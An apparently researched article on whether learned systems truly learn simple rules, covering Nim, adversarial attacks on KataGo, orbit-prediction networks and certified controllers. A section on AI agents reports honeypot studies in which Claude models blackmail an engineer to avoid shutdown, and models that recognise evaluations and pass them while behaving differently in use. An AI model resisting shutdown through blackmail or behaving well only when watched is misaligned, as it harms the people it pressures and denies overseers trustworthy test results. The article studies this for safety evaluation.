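| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The winning method is to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Here the eights and ones columns are odd, and only removing the whole heap of 9 makes every column even. Any reply changes at least one binary digit of one heap, which makes some column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again. The empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps doing this takes the last counter.

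*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes training an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It distinguishes a "champion", which wins from the starting position, from an "expert", which plays correctly in every position. The program reached champion level on very small boards, but learning deteriorated quickly as boards grew. It could not handle ten heaps, although Zhou and Riis had expected such a simple game to be manageable with more than 50. On larger boards, the network's moves and its estimates of who was winning were often no better than random.

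The limit here is a small board, or the last moves on a larger one. The board with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 has only 3,840 positions, so a program can play it well by memory and search. A board with ten heaps in the same pattern has about 3.7 billion. A tester who looked only at small boards would see correct play and might conclude that the program had learned the rule. Nim is a clear case in which a program agrees with the rule in the limit but has no skill far from it.

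Nim is an unusually hard case, though. Zhou and Riis explain that hiding even a small part of the board removes all information about who is winning, because one unseen counter can turn an even column odd. In chess or Go, seeing most of the board still gives a fair indication of the result. They attribute the failure to a "representational bottleneck", but they also cite networks with hand-set weights that compute perfectly whether a number is odd or even, so the obstacle is that training doesn't produce such weights.

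### Go: exact endgames and circular groups

Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture groups by surrounding them completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, also learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. Late in a game, safe stones can divide the board into small, separate regions. An exact solver can then value each region separately and combine the results, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long.

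Husna and Müller compared KataGo with such a solver. Their hardest test was a set of 22 puzzles from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White can win by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58% of them, or 74% with a small search. With search, it found a winning move in 98% of easier positions taken from perfectly played games. When KataGo played against the solver from winning positions of this easier kind, it won 90.8% of games.

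The results for KataGo are the opposite of those for Nim. The program is superhuman over the whole game of Go but makes mistakes in the part that mathematicians can solve exactly. Husna and Müller found that it often takes a simple capture when a move in a long corridor is worth slightly more. Searching longer raised the success rate at first and then lowered it. In one puzzle, KataGo rated every move as probably losing, including the one that wins.

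KataGo's best-known weakness appears in positions very different from these puzzles, and an opponent can create them deliberately. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained specifically to beat KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains how the attack works. The attacker forms a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but still estimates a high probability of winning, even many moves after its position is lost.

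The attack won over 97% of games against KataGo and could succeed even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. One member of the team learned to carry it out without a computer. The attacking program loses to amateurs.

KataGo's developer began training against this attack in December 2022 by starting a small share of practice games from positions with circular groups. The resulting networks defended well against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then retrained the attacker against these networks. They also tested a defence that alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and another that replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a transformer can relate distant points directly.

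| Defended program | Games won by a newly trained circular attack | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences gave some protection. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained against, and one new attack that won 81% of games against a shallow search won only 4% against a search eight times as deep. But Tseng and colleagues always found some circular attack that worked, often using a small fraction of the computing power spent on the defence. The new attacks differed from the old ones in details that hardly matter to a human player, such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Passing a test that includes only the attacks a network has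 trained against is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand a new variation.

A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about this research, suggests that KataGo hasn't learned to handle circular groups well because they are rare when it plays itself, and that each attacker finds one or two of many flaws. This explanation is plausible, and Leela's mistakes in rare types of endgame fit it.

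Later designs have resisted the original attack better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Compared with a purely convolutional network, this cut the error in recognising circular patterns from 2.58 to 1.07 and the attack's success probability from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 recorded games by the original attacker. A newly trained attacker would be a much harder test, since Tseng and colleagues found fixed attacks fairly easy to defend against.

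According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, work on blind spots continued through 2025. In August 2026 KataGo began switching its main training run to transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks. The 2024 results give no reason to expect that this change alone will remove the weakness.

### Positions without an exact answer

Slides from the University of Alberta (2024), where Müller's group works, discuss whether anyone can estimate how close these programs are to perfect play. This is possible for specific endgames but not in general, because the openings and middle games of chess and Go are too complicated to solve. The endgame tables give Leela's exact error rate in positions with four pieces, but no such figure exists for positions with 20. Beating every human and every other program wouldn't establish that error rate either, because none of them plays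 perfectly.

Testers can find some errors without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares the chess engine Leela's evaluations of positions that must have the same value. For example, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a position with no pawns and no castling. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If it gives 0.5 to a position and −0.1 to its reflection, at least one score is wrong by 0.3 or more, whatever the true value is.

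The rules of a game also give an exact test at every stage of play, but only of whether a move is legal. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies this test to models that generate sequences of moves. In one version, the opponent always chooses the legal move most likely to lead the model to reply with an illegal one.

Both methods can prove that a system is wrong, but passing them doesn't limit how wrong it might be. A program could play only legal moves, give a position and its reflection the same score, and still score both incorrectly.

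## Whether matching the rule means the system has learned it

A learned system that agrees with a simple rule may have learned that rule or something equivalent, in which case it should keep agreeing when conditions change. It may instead have fitted its training cases, like the Nim program that played well only on small boards. The outputs on familiar cases look the same either way. Planetary motion is a good subject for testing which has happened, because the correct rule is well known.

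### An accurate predictor of orbits

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², and his laws also cover tides and cannonballs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained only to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics.

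They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

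The team then fine-tuned the network, or trained it briefly on a new task, to output the force on a planet. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force across thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data, on these predictions. On five samples of predictions, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not contain the distance.

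As a control, Vafa and colleagues used an "oracle", a simple method that has the true masses, positions and velocities and predicts each force from the two most similar labelled cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the labels were sufficient for recovering the law and the search could find it.

The strange formulas deserve less weight than the poor predictions behind them. If the predictions follow no short law, the search returns whatever formula fits that sample best. Five formulas therefore do not show that the network contains five laws, and Vafa and colleagues say only that it extrapolates as if it did.

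The orbit of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does, so the force cannot be worked out from the orbit alone. To make the test fair, the team included two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which leaves only the distance to vary. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal both masses. The search then gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong.

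### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and the network might have done poorly on it by chance. Vafa and colleagues therefore built a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Infinitely many functions fit a small data set, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others. A learner that has acquired Newtonian mechanics should settle on functions of the state, which here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

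The probe works as follows:

1. Make up a quantity that is a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state.
2. Compute this quantity at one point on each of 100 orbits, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on these 100 examples.
3. Repeat with new weights until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Run all the copies on the same new inputs and measure, for each pair of inputs, how far apart the outputs are.
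5. Do the same with an oracle that has the true state, and plot the network's distances against the oracle's.

Many functions fit 100 examples, so no single output is right or wrong here. The probe checks only whether the network gives similar outputs for inputs with similar states. If it does, the points in the plot lie along the diagonal. The orbit network's points did not, because it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

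The probe is simpler when the states can be listed, as in the board game Othello. Each board gets a random label, 0 or 1. After the model is fine-tuned on these labels, two move sequences that lead to the same board should get the same output, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Vafa and colleagues score each property from 0, for no information, to 1. A transformer trained on Othello games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 on the first property and 0.62 on the second. A copy with random starting weights, fine-tuned on the same labels, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on millions of games had not made the network's extrapolation follow the board state more closely.

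The network seems partly to group boards by their legal moves. Its score for telling two different boards apart was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. A related network, fine-tuned to output the whole board, often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves, which is enough for the task it was first trained on.

A network with a low score may still have learned something about the board. When fine-tuned to predict which player has more pieces, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from random weights. Across the networks tested, those with better probe scores tended to do better on such tasks, although the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task.

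Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 on five simulated orbits. Each model received the whole orbit and ten force values, without being told what the values represented, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. However, the trial was small, and working out what unlabeled numbers represent is a different problem from applying a known law.

### Bins, noise and context length

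*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to design choices, starting with how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis, which runs from −50 to 50 times the Earth–Sun distance, into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. The network receives the bin's number as if it were a word. Each bin starts training with a random list of 768 numbers unrelated to its neighbours' lists, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

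To measure this, Liu and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of those 768 numbers in the trained network that best recovers the position. The R² was about 0.86. The weighted sum recovered the coarse layout, but a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that doesn't reliably represent the distance between two points will struggle to compute a force that depends on it, unless the network stores positions in some more complicated form that a weighted sum misses. More bins make the problem worse. In experiments on simple waves, doubling the number of bins meant the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

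Feeding in the coordinates directly avoids the problem, but small errors then build up because each predicted position becomes an input for the next prediction. The simulated planet soon falls into the sun or flies off. Vafa and colleagues had tried direct coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the input positions during training, so that the network trained on inputs as inaccurate as its own earlier outputs. The best noise level was 0.1, for orbits with semi-major axes between 0.5 and 2. With the noise tuned, direct coordinates worked better than bins at every amount of training data.

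Even then, the network did not represent forces precisely. How precisely it represented them depended on its context length, the number of past positions it receives. Liu and colleagues again looked for weighted sums of the network's internal values, this time to recover the force on the planet and the size and shape of its elliptical orbit.

| Positions received | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
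|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network can work out the ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have. With two, there is too little of the curve to continue, and the natural method is Newton's:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

where Δt is the time between positions. The first two terms carry on in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. In these simulations, the acceleration depends only on where the planet is.

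The long-context network predicted more accurately. If each coordinate is off by 0.1 and positions are 0.2 time units apart, a velocity calculated from two positions is off by about 0.7 in each direction, while a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at a speed of only 1. Using a hundred positions averages out most of this error. Anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy on familiar orbits would therefore pick the long-context one, which continues ellipses.

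This is good evidence that design affects what a network represents, but it does not overturn the earlier result. A weighted sum that recovers the force shows that the network contains the information, but not that its predictions depend on it. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so it is unknown whether the force-based network would extrapolate as Newton's law requires.

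### Orbits unlike the training data

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network which computes forces will also predict motion unlike anything in its training data, while one that continues curves will not. They report no test of this, and I expect the answer to depend on how the new motion differs from the training data.

If the star were twice as heavy, the two-position network would bend the planet's path only half as much as it should. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its star pulls, so the network must have the strength of the pull built in, and all of its training orbits had the same sun. Three positions are enough to show the acceleration, so a network with a longer context at least receives the information it needs. If a passing body instead knocked the planet onto a new orbit around the same sun, the two-position network would have the advantage.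 It could continue correctly after two new positions, while the other would still be receiving dozens of positions from the old orbit.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured transfer to altered orbits in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, although on different networks. They trained transformers with the same 7,000 bins and gave several of the networks extra training signals. Each network learned the direction of the force from 25 labelled points per orbit, and they then applied the network to altered orbits without further training. The table shows the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle.

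| | Original orbits | More elongated orbits | Star twice as heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.271 |
| Best of nine variants | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.413 |

The best variant uses positions relative to the star, and its training included predicting how its internal values would change as the planet moved. It kept most of its lead on the altered orbits, but a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of about 57°. The changes were also mild, because the elongated orbits were within the range of the original training data and the direction of the force at a given position does not depend on the star's mass. Each row comes from a single training run.

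The network variant with the smallest position error on ordinary orbits was no longer the most accurate on very elongated orbits or on much longer forecasts.

Christou and colleagues also built the general form of the equations of motion into a network that predicts a damped pendulum's motion from images. Its error in acceleration was 0.41 for the pendulum it was trained on but rose to 2.74 for one with a longer rod, because the network had no input for the rod's length and still used the training pendulum's constants. An ordinary network had errors of about 10 in both cases, so building in the right kind of equation helped a great deal.

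### From predictors to controllers

All of these networks predict motion without affecting it, whereas a controller's errors feed back into the system. A controller also needs fewer physical concepts than a physicist does. In one variable, for example, LQR only multiplies the state by a constant and has no term for force or energy. A controller whose weights stay fixed in use could act correctly everywhere and still do badly when fine-tuned to output another quantity, so a poor result on the inductive bias probe is not in itself a fault.

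The difference between continuing a curve and responding to the state also applies to learned controllers. In the system dx/dt = x + u under LQR, without disturbances, the state and the action both shrink in proportion to exp(−1.414t), so in recordings made every 0.1 time units, each action is 0.868 times the previous one. A network that receives its own last action could match these recordings perfectly by multiplying that action by 0.868, without using the state at all. If a gust then shifts x by 0.1, the network does not respond, and the shift grows to 2 within three time units.

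Slightly changing the present state while holding the past actions fixed would reveal this controller's fault, because the measured gain would be 0 instead of −2.414. Comparing the controller with LQR on recorded runs would not reveal it. A tester of any controller that uses past measurements or actions should therefore vary the present state separately from the history.

The Othello result has a counterpart too. If the motor's force cannot exceed 1, LQR applies full force at every x beyond 0.414. Training on those actions does not require the network to distinguish x = 0.5 from x = 0.9. Someone who later installs a stronger motor and fine-tunes the controller cannot assume that the network already distinguishes these states.

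### Training an AI agent on its test

General-purpose AI agents have no reference rule as exact as LQR, but in some situations the right action is obvious. For example, an agent should not blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Developers test for such behavior with "honeypots", fictional scenarios that give the agent a goal and an unethical way to reach it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's older Claude models to behave well in these scenarios and examined whether the improvement extended beyond them.

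Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three honeypots. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did not misbehave lowered the rate only to 15%. When the example responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and using roughly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations far from its training.

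In another data set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better in the wider assessment. In a separate experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

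The evidence only partly supports the view that examples of good actions teach a model only to pass the test, while reasons teach it the rule. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so changing the topic alone achieved little. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that the training teaches ethical reasoning, but acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their methods work. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on what is right.

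The problem persists in newer models. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Training methods chosen to raise test scores can still generalize beyond those tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that raised scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark left out of the search, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks may have helped, since a narrow fix is less likely to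 satisfy all of them.

Readers of a test result need to know whether the training data included similar cases, because if it did, a pass hardly changes the odds that the system has learned the rule.

### Tests that a system can recognise

Recent models also recognise evaluations more often than earlier ones did. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* mentions that Anthropic has studied this tendency in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass the test but may behave differently in use. Its written reasoning may not show this. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

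Simple limiting cases may be especially easy to recognise because they lack details found in real use. A honeypot might consist of one goal and a handful of emails, one of which reveals a damaging secret, whereas an agent doing real office work would have hundreds of dull emails and several unrelated tasks. Tests of controllers can be just as artificial. To measure one entry of the gain for the cart and pole, a tester might set three of the four state variables to exactly zero and nudge the fourth, but noisy sensors almost never produce three exact zeros. If developers included such inputs in training, the network may have fitted them separately, without any intention to treat them as a special case.

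The usual reply is that testers can vary the cases and keep them out of training. This is easy for controllers, because LQR gives the right action for any small deviation with little computation. After training, the tester can draw new values of all four variables at random for each case, add realistic sensor noise, and compare the network's action with LQR's for the same readings. If the network does clearly worse on these new cases than on the published ones, it has fitted the published ones.

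For agents, testers can change the names and the setting, and place the decision in the middle of ordinary work. Kutasov and colleagues also chose models whose initial training finished before Anthropic published the honeypots, so the models could not have learned about them during that training.

Withheld cases become less useful over time if developers repeatedly use scores on them to choose between versions of a system, because this gradually fits the system to those cases too. New scenarios written from an old template may also share whatever made the old ones recognisable. For controllers, new cases must also stay close enough to the equilibrium for LQR to be a fair reference.

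## Engineering checks that cover more than the limit

Matching LQR's gain doesn't show how large a disturbance a controller can handle, so engineers add checks that don't need a reference rule to be right everywhere.

### Certifying a region

A Lyapunov function assigns a number V to each state. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every motion of the closed loop. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves roughly like this near the hanging position.

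Take the system dx/dt = x + x³ + u under LQR. The closed loop is dx/dt = −1.414x + x³. With V = x², the rate of change is

dV/dt = 2x(−1.414x + x³) = 2x²(x² − 1.414).

This is negative for every nonzero x with |x| below 1.189. If the state starts in that interval, V keeps falling, so the state never reaches either end and must approach zero. The earlier guarantee for the same closed loop, which relied on a bound on how fast the controller's slope changes, held only up to |x| = 0.47.

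The calculation can also allow for model error. If the linear drift might be as strong as 1.2x, the bracket becomes x² − 1.214 and the certified interval shrinks to |x| < 1.10. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) computes such regions for neural controllers.

With several state variables, the state can leave a chosen box even if V falls everywhere inside it. Take V = x² + 4y² on the box where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. A state that moves from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.1, 0.5) lowers V from 4.05 to 2.21 but leaves the box, and V may rise again outside it. The proof works only for a set that the state cannot leave without raising V. The largest set of the form V < c that fits in this box is the ellipse V < 1, which covers 39% of the box.

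For a neural controller, a program has to do the algebra by dividing the region into cells and computing a guaranteed upper bound on dV/dt in each. In the one-variable example, x² is at most 0.36 on the cell from 0.5 to 0.6, so one calculation shows that dV/dt is at most −0.53 throughout the cell. If the bound is not negative, the program splits the cell and tries again. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 100 cells for two variables and ten billion for ten variables.

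### Results for neural controllers

LQR is a common starting point. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a network to imitate LQR, then train a Lyapunov function V, and then adjust both until a program can certify them. They tried six forms of V on a pendulum and on a vehicle following a circular path, and 59 of 60 runs succeeded within the 15-minute limit. For the pendulum, the average certified area ranged from 112 to 821 depending on the form of V, so a small certified area can mean a poor V rather than a poor controller.

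Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, start from a finished controller and look only for V. They build V from threshold units, so it is piecewise linear, and check the pieces in parallel using the exact equations of motion. For a robot arm with two joints, V had 3,010 pieces. Finding and certifying it took 53 minutes, and a single check of the finished function took 143 seconds. Two leading general-purpose verifiers did not finish that check within an hour.

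*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) handles ten state variables by proving a different property. It shows that any two trajectories of a simulated quadrotor approach each other as long as both trajectories and a shortest path between them stay inside a certain region. It does not prove that the trajectories stay there. Some simulated flights left the region and came back, which the proof doesn't cover.

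| System | State variables | Controller network | Time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, controller trained too | 2 | 177 parameters | 3–6 minutes | Return to a small neighbourhood of the target |
| Pendulum, finished controller | 2 | 2 layers of 6 units | 11 seconds | V falls throughout a box |
| Two-joint arm, finished controller | 4 | 4 layers of 64 units | 53 minutes | V falls throughout a box |
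| Quadrotor, controller trained too | 10 | 2 layers of 32 units | 11 minutes | Trajectories approach each other inside a region |

These times come from different computers and cover different amounts of work, so they give only a rough idea of how long such checks take. The guarantees differ too. Yarbrough and colleagues count the whole box as certified, but a state may leave a box while V falls. One of their test systems, which has no controller, is dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂, on a box from −10 to 10. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ grows to about 8,100 before falling back toward zero. This system converges to the origin from every starting point, but a check confined to the box could not establish that.

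Verification took much longer for larger systems in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). Controllers with two state variables took about four seconds to verify, but a cart and pole with four took 21 hours. For a quadrotor with six, 58 hours of verification proved only that the state cannot leave a certain set. For a quadrotor with twelve, the researchers instead simulated more than a million random starts. All of them converged, which puts the failure rate among such starts below about three in a million with 95% confidence but does not guarantee that an untested start will converge.

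Better software keeps lowering these times, but Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a piecewise linear V is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### The gap next to the target

Most of these certificates leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, because dV/dt goes to zero there. In the one-variable example, dV/dt is about −0.000003 at x = 0.001. A program whose bounds are off by up to 0.0001 cannot confirm that V falls when |x| is below about 0.006. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out only a millionth of a unit in each direction and report that three other tools leave out between about 0.0001 and 0.1. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that, because of this gap, their check does not establish asymptotic stability at the target.

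Verification that leaves out the region near the target can miss a basic error. *LLM2Cert* (2026) describes a controller that a solver had verified at distances between 0.1 and 0.8 from the target. The controller did not give the action of exactly 1 needed to stay at the target, so the target was not an equilibrium. Li and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in two other methods. A correspondence-limit test would catch this mistake in its first step, which checks the action at the target.

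The two kinds of check therefore complement each other. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a solver for the outer region and analyses the linearised system in a small ball around the target. In the one-variable example, the correct gain and the bound on the slope guarantee a return to the target from within 0.47, which easily covers a gap of 0.006. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) instead uses a Lyapunov function whose certificate includes the states next to the target.

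Every certificate also depends on the equations the engineer supplied. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability problem in which a small network replaces the equations of a quadrotor. This makes the problem easier for verifiers, but a proof about the small network applies to the quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

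### Using a simple rule to find failures

When a proof takes too long, engineers can instead search for failures, a method called falsification. A safety limit such as "stay within 2 metres of the centre line" gives every simulated run a margin. A car that strays 1.5 metres has a margin of 0.5 metres, and one that strays 2.2 metres has a margin of −0.2 metres and breaks the limit. The search program alters the starting state at random and keeps alterations that reduce the margin. It occasionally keeps one that increases the margin, to avoid getting stuck.

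The search needs a great many runs, and executing a network at every step is slow. In one test of a self-driving controller, it took 79% of the total time. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, present a tool called Synthify that replaces the network with one or a few linear rules during the search:

1. Synthify adjusts the linear rule's coefficients until its actions are close to the network's in simulation. For the self-driving network, the result was steering = 0.207 × angle − 0.313 × distance − 0.272.
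2. It searches for a start from which the linear rule breaks a safety limit.
3. It reruns that start with the real network. If the network fails too, Synthify reports the failure. If not, it adjusts the linear rule and continues.

When a system has many safety limits, an ordinary search tends to break the easiest one repeatedly. Synthify picks its next limit at random nine times in ten, and otherwise picks the one with the lowest margin so far.

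Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, an established search tool, on eight simulated systems, including a cart and pole, a quadcopter and lines of four or eight cars. The controllers had between 440 and 1,200 units.

| | Synthify | PSY-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that found a failure | 100% | 54.5% |
| Failures found in ten minutes | 330 | 42 |
| Seconds to find one failure | 2.6 | 33.2 |
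| Share of safety limits broken | 84% | 35% |

The third row covers only the five systems on which PSY-TaLiRo found any failures. When the team removed the linear rule and searched with the network itself, the success rate fell to 51.7%, and 50 searches took 781 seconds instead of 97. The linear rule therefore seems to make searches both faster and more likely to find failures.

Shi and colleagues took their eight systems from a set of 15 and left out the other seven because those had never broken a safety limit in earlier experiments. The perfect success rate therefore shows that Synthify is good at finding failures in controllers that are known to fail. It provides little evidence about how often learned controllers fail, or whether Synthify would find a very rare failure.

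Synthify uses a simple rule in the opposite way from a correspondence-limit test. In that test, the rule has to be right, and a departure from it near the limit counts against the network. Synthify's rule only has to resemble the network, including its faults. The steering rule above gives −0.272 even when the car is on the centre line and pointing along it. That would be a mistake in a reference rule for a straight road, but it does no harm here because Synthify checks every failure on the real network.

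The search results depend heavily on the range over which the tool fits the rule. One example is the earlier controller for dx/dt = x + u, which adds 10 × max(0, x − 1) to LQR, with x required to stay between −2 and 2. A linear rule fitted only near zero is LQR itself, which never fails, so a search using it would find no failures. The best linear fit over the whole range is about u = −0.85x + 1.25, which takes x past the limit from every start. The real controller fails only from starts above 1.16, so about four in five alarms would be false, but the rest would be real failures that no comparison near zero could reveal.

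### A verified controller in reserve

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that a controller is safe, so engineers may also keep a simple verified controller as a backup. In the Simplex design, the learned controller normally runs the system while a monitor tracks the system's state. The monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover.

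Suppose the system is dx/dt = x + x³ + u and the simple controller is LQR, which recovers from |x| below 1.189. The learned controller is again LQR plus 10 × max(0, x − 1). It passes every test near zero, but the state diverges from any starting point above about 1.04. Matching LQR in the limit doesn't prevent this divergence, but switching to LQR before x reaches 1.189 does.

How early the monitor must switch depends on how far the state can move between two checks. Suppose the action is limited to 10 in either direction. In the worst case, the learned controller pushes outward with full force the whole time. If the monitor checks every 0.01 time units, the state can move about 0.13 between checks, so the monitor has to switch at 1.06. If it checks every 0.1 time units, it has to switch at 0.09, which leaves the learned controller very little to do.

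Setting these thresholds requires knowing the simple controller's region of attraction. An engineer who relied on LQR's proof for the linear model would conclude that LQR recovers from anywhere and might set the switch at 1.3, but from there the state diverges under LQR as well. Underestimating the region is safer, since it only makes the monitor interfere more often than necessary.

Switching to the simple controller outside its region can prevent a recovery that would otherwise have happened. The exact optimal controller for this system recovers from every starting state. If a gust pushed x to 1.5 and a monitor then switched from the optimal controller to LQR, the system would not recover. The same could happen with the simulated drone in the earlier experiments, where networks with an LQR term recovered from some starting states from which LQR alone did not. A monitor's design must therefore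 also specify what to do in states that neither controller's proof covers.

### Verified conditions during learning

Another approach lets the learner choose only among provably safe actions. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, begin with a model that lists the permitted actions and the equations of motion. They use a theorem prover to show that no sequence of permitted actions leads to an unsafe state. Software then turns the model into two checks that run while the machine operates. One tests whether a proposed action is permitted, and the other whether the machine has just moved as the model predicts.

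A car approaching a stationary obstacle illustrates both. Suppose it travels at 20 metres per second, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared or brake at 5, and makes a decision every half second. If it accelerates now, it covers 10.25 metres before the next decision and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 44.1 metres to stop, so accelerating is safe only if the obstacle is more than 54.35 metres away. If every decision meets this condition, the car can always stop in time.

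The second condition compares the measured motion with the prediction. After half a second the car should have covered 10.25 metres and reached 21 metres per second. If it is moving at 21.8 metres per second, perhaps because the road slopes downhill, the model no longer describes the car's motion and the calculated stopping distance may be wrong. Noisy sensor readings never match the prediction exactly, so a practical model has to allow a range. The permitted actions must be more cautious as that range widens.

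Fulton and Platzer prove that a learner restricted in this way stays safe during and after training, as long as the motion fits the model. Simplex relies on one fixed controller in an emergency, whereas here the learner can use any permitted action and look for the most efficient one. The proof applies whether or not the learner's actions resemble a reference rule, and it does not establish how well the learner performs.

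When the motion no longer fits the model, the method lets the learner take any action, because the proof then gives no reason to prefer the actions it normally permits. In simulated experiments with adaptive cruise control, Fulton and Platzer rewarded the learner for returning to conditions the model describes. This reduced the number of unsafe states but did not guarantee safety. They call these experiments preliminary.

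### Aviation guidance and a controller in orbit

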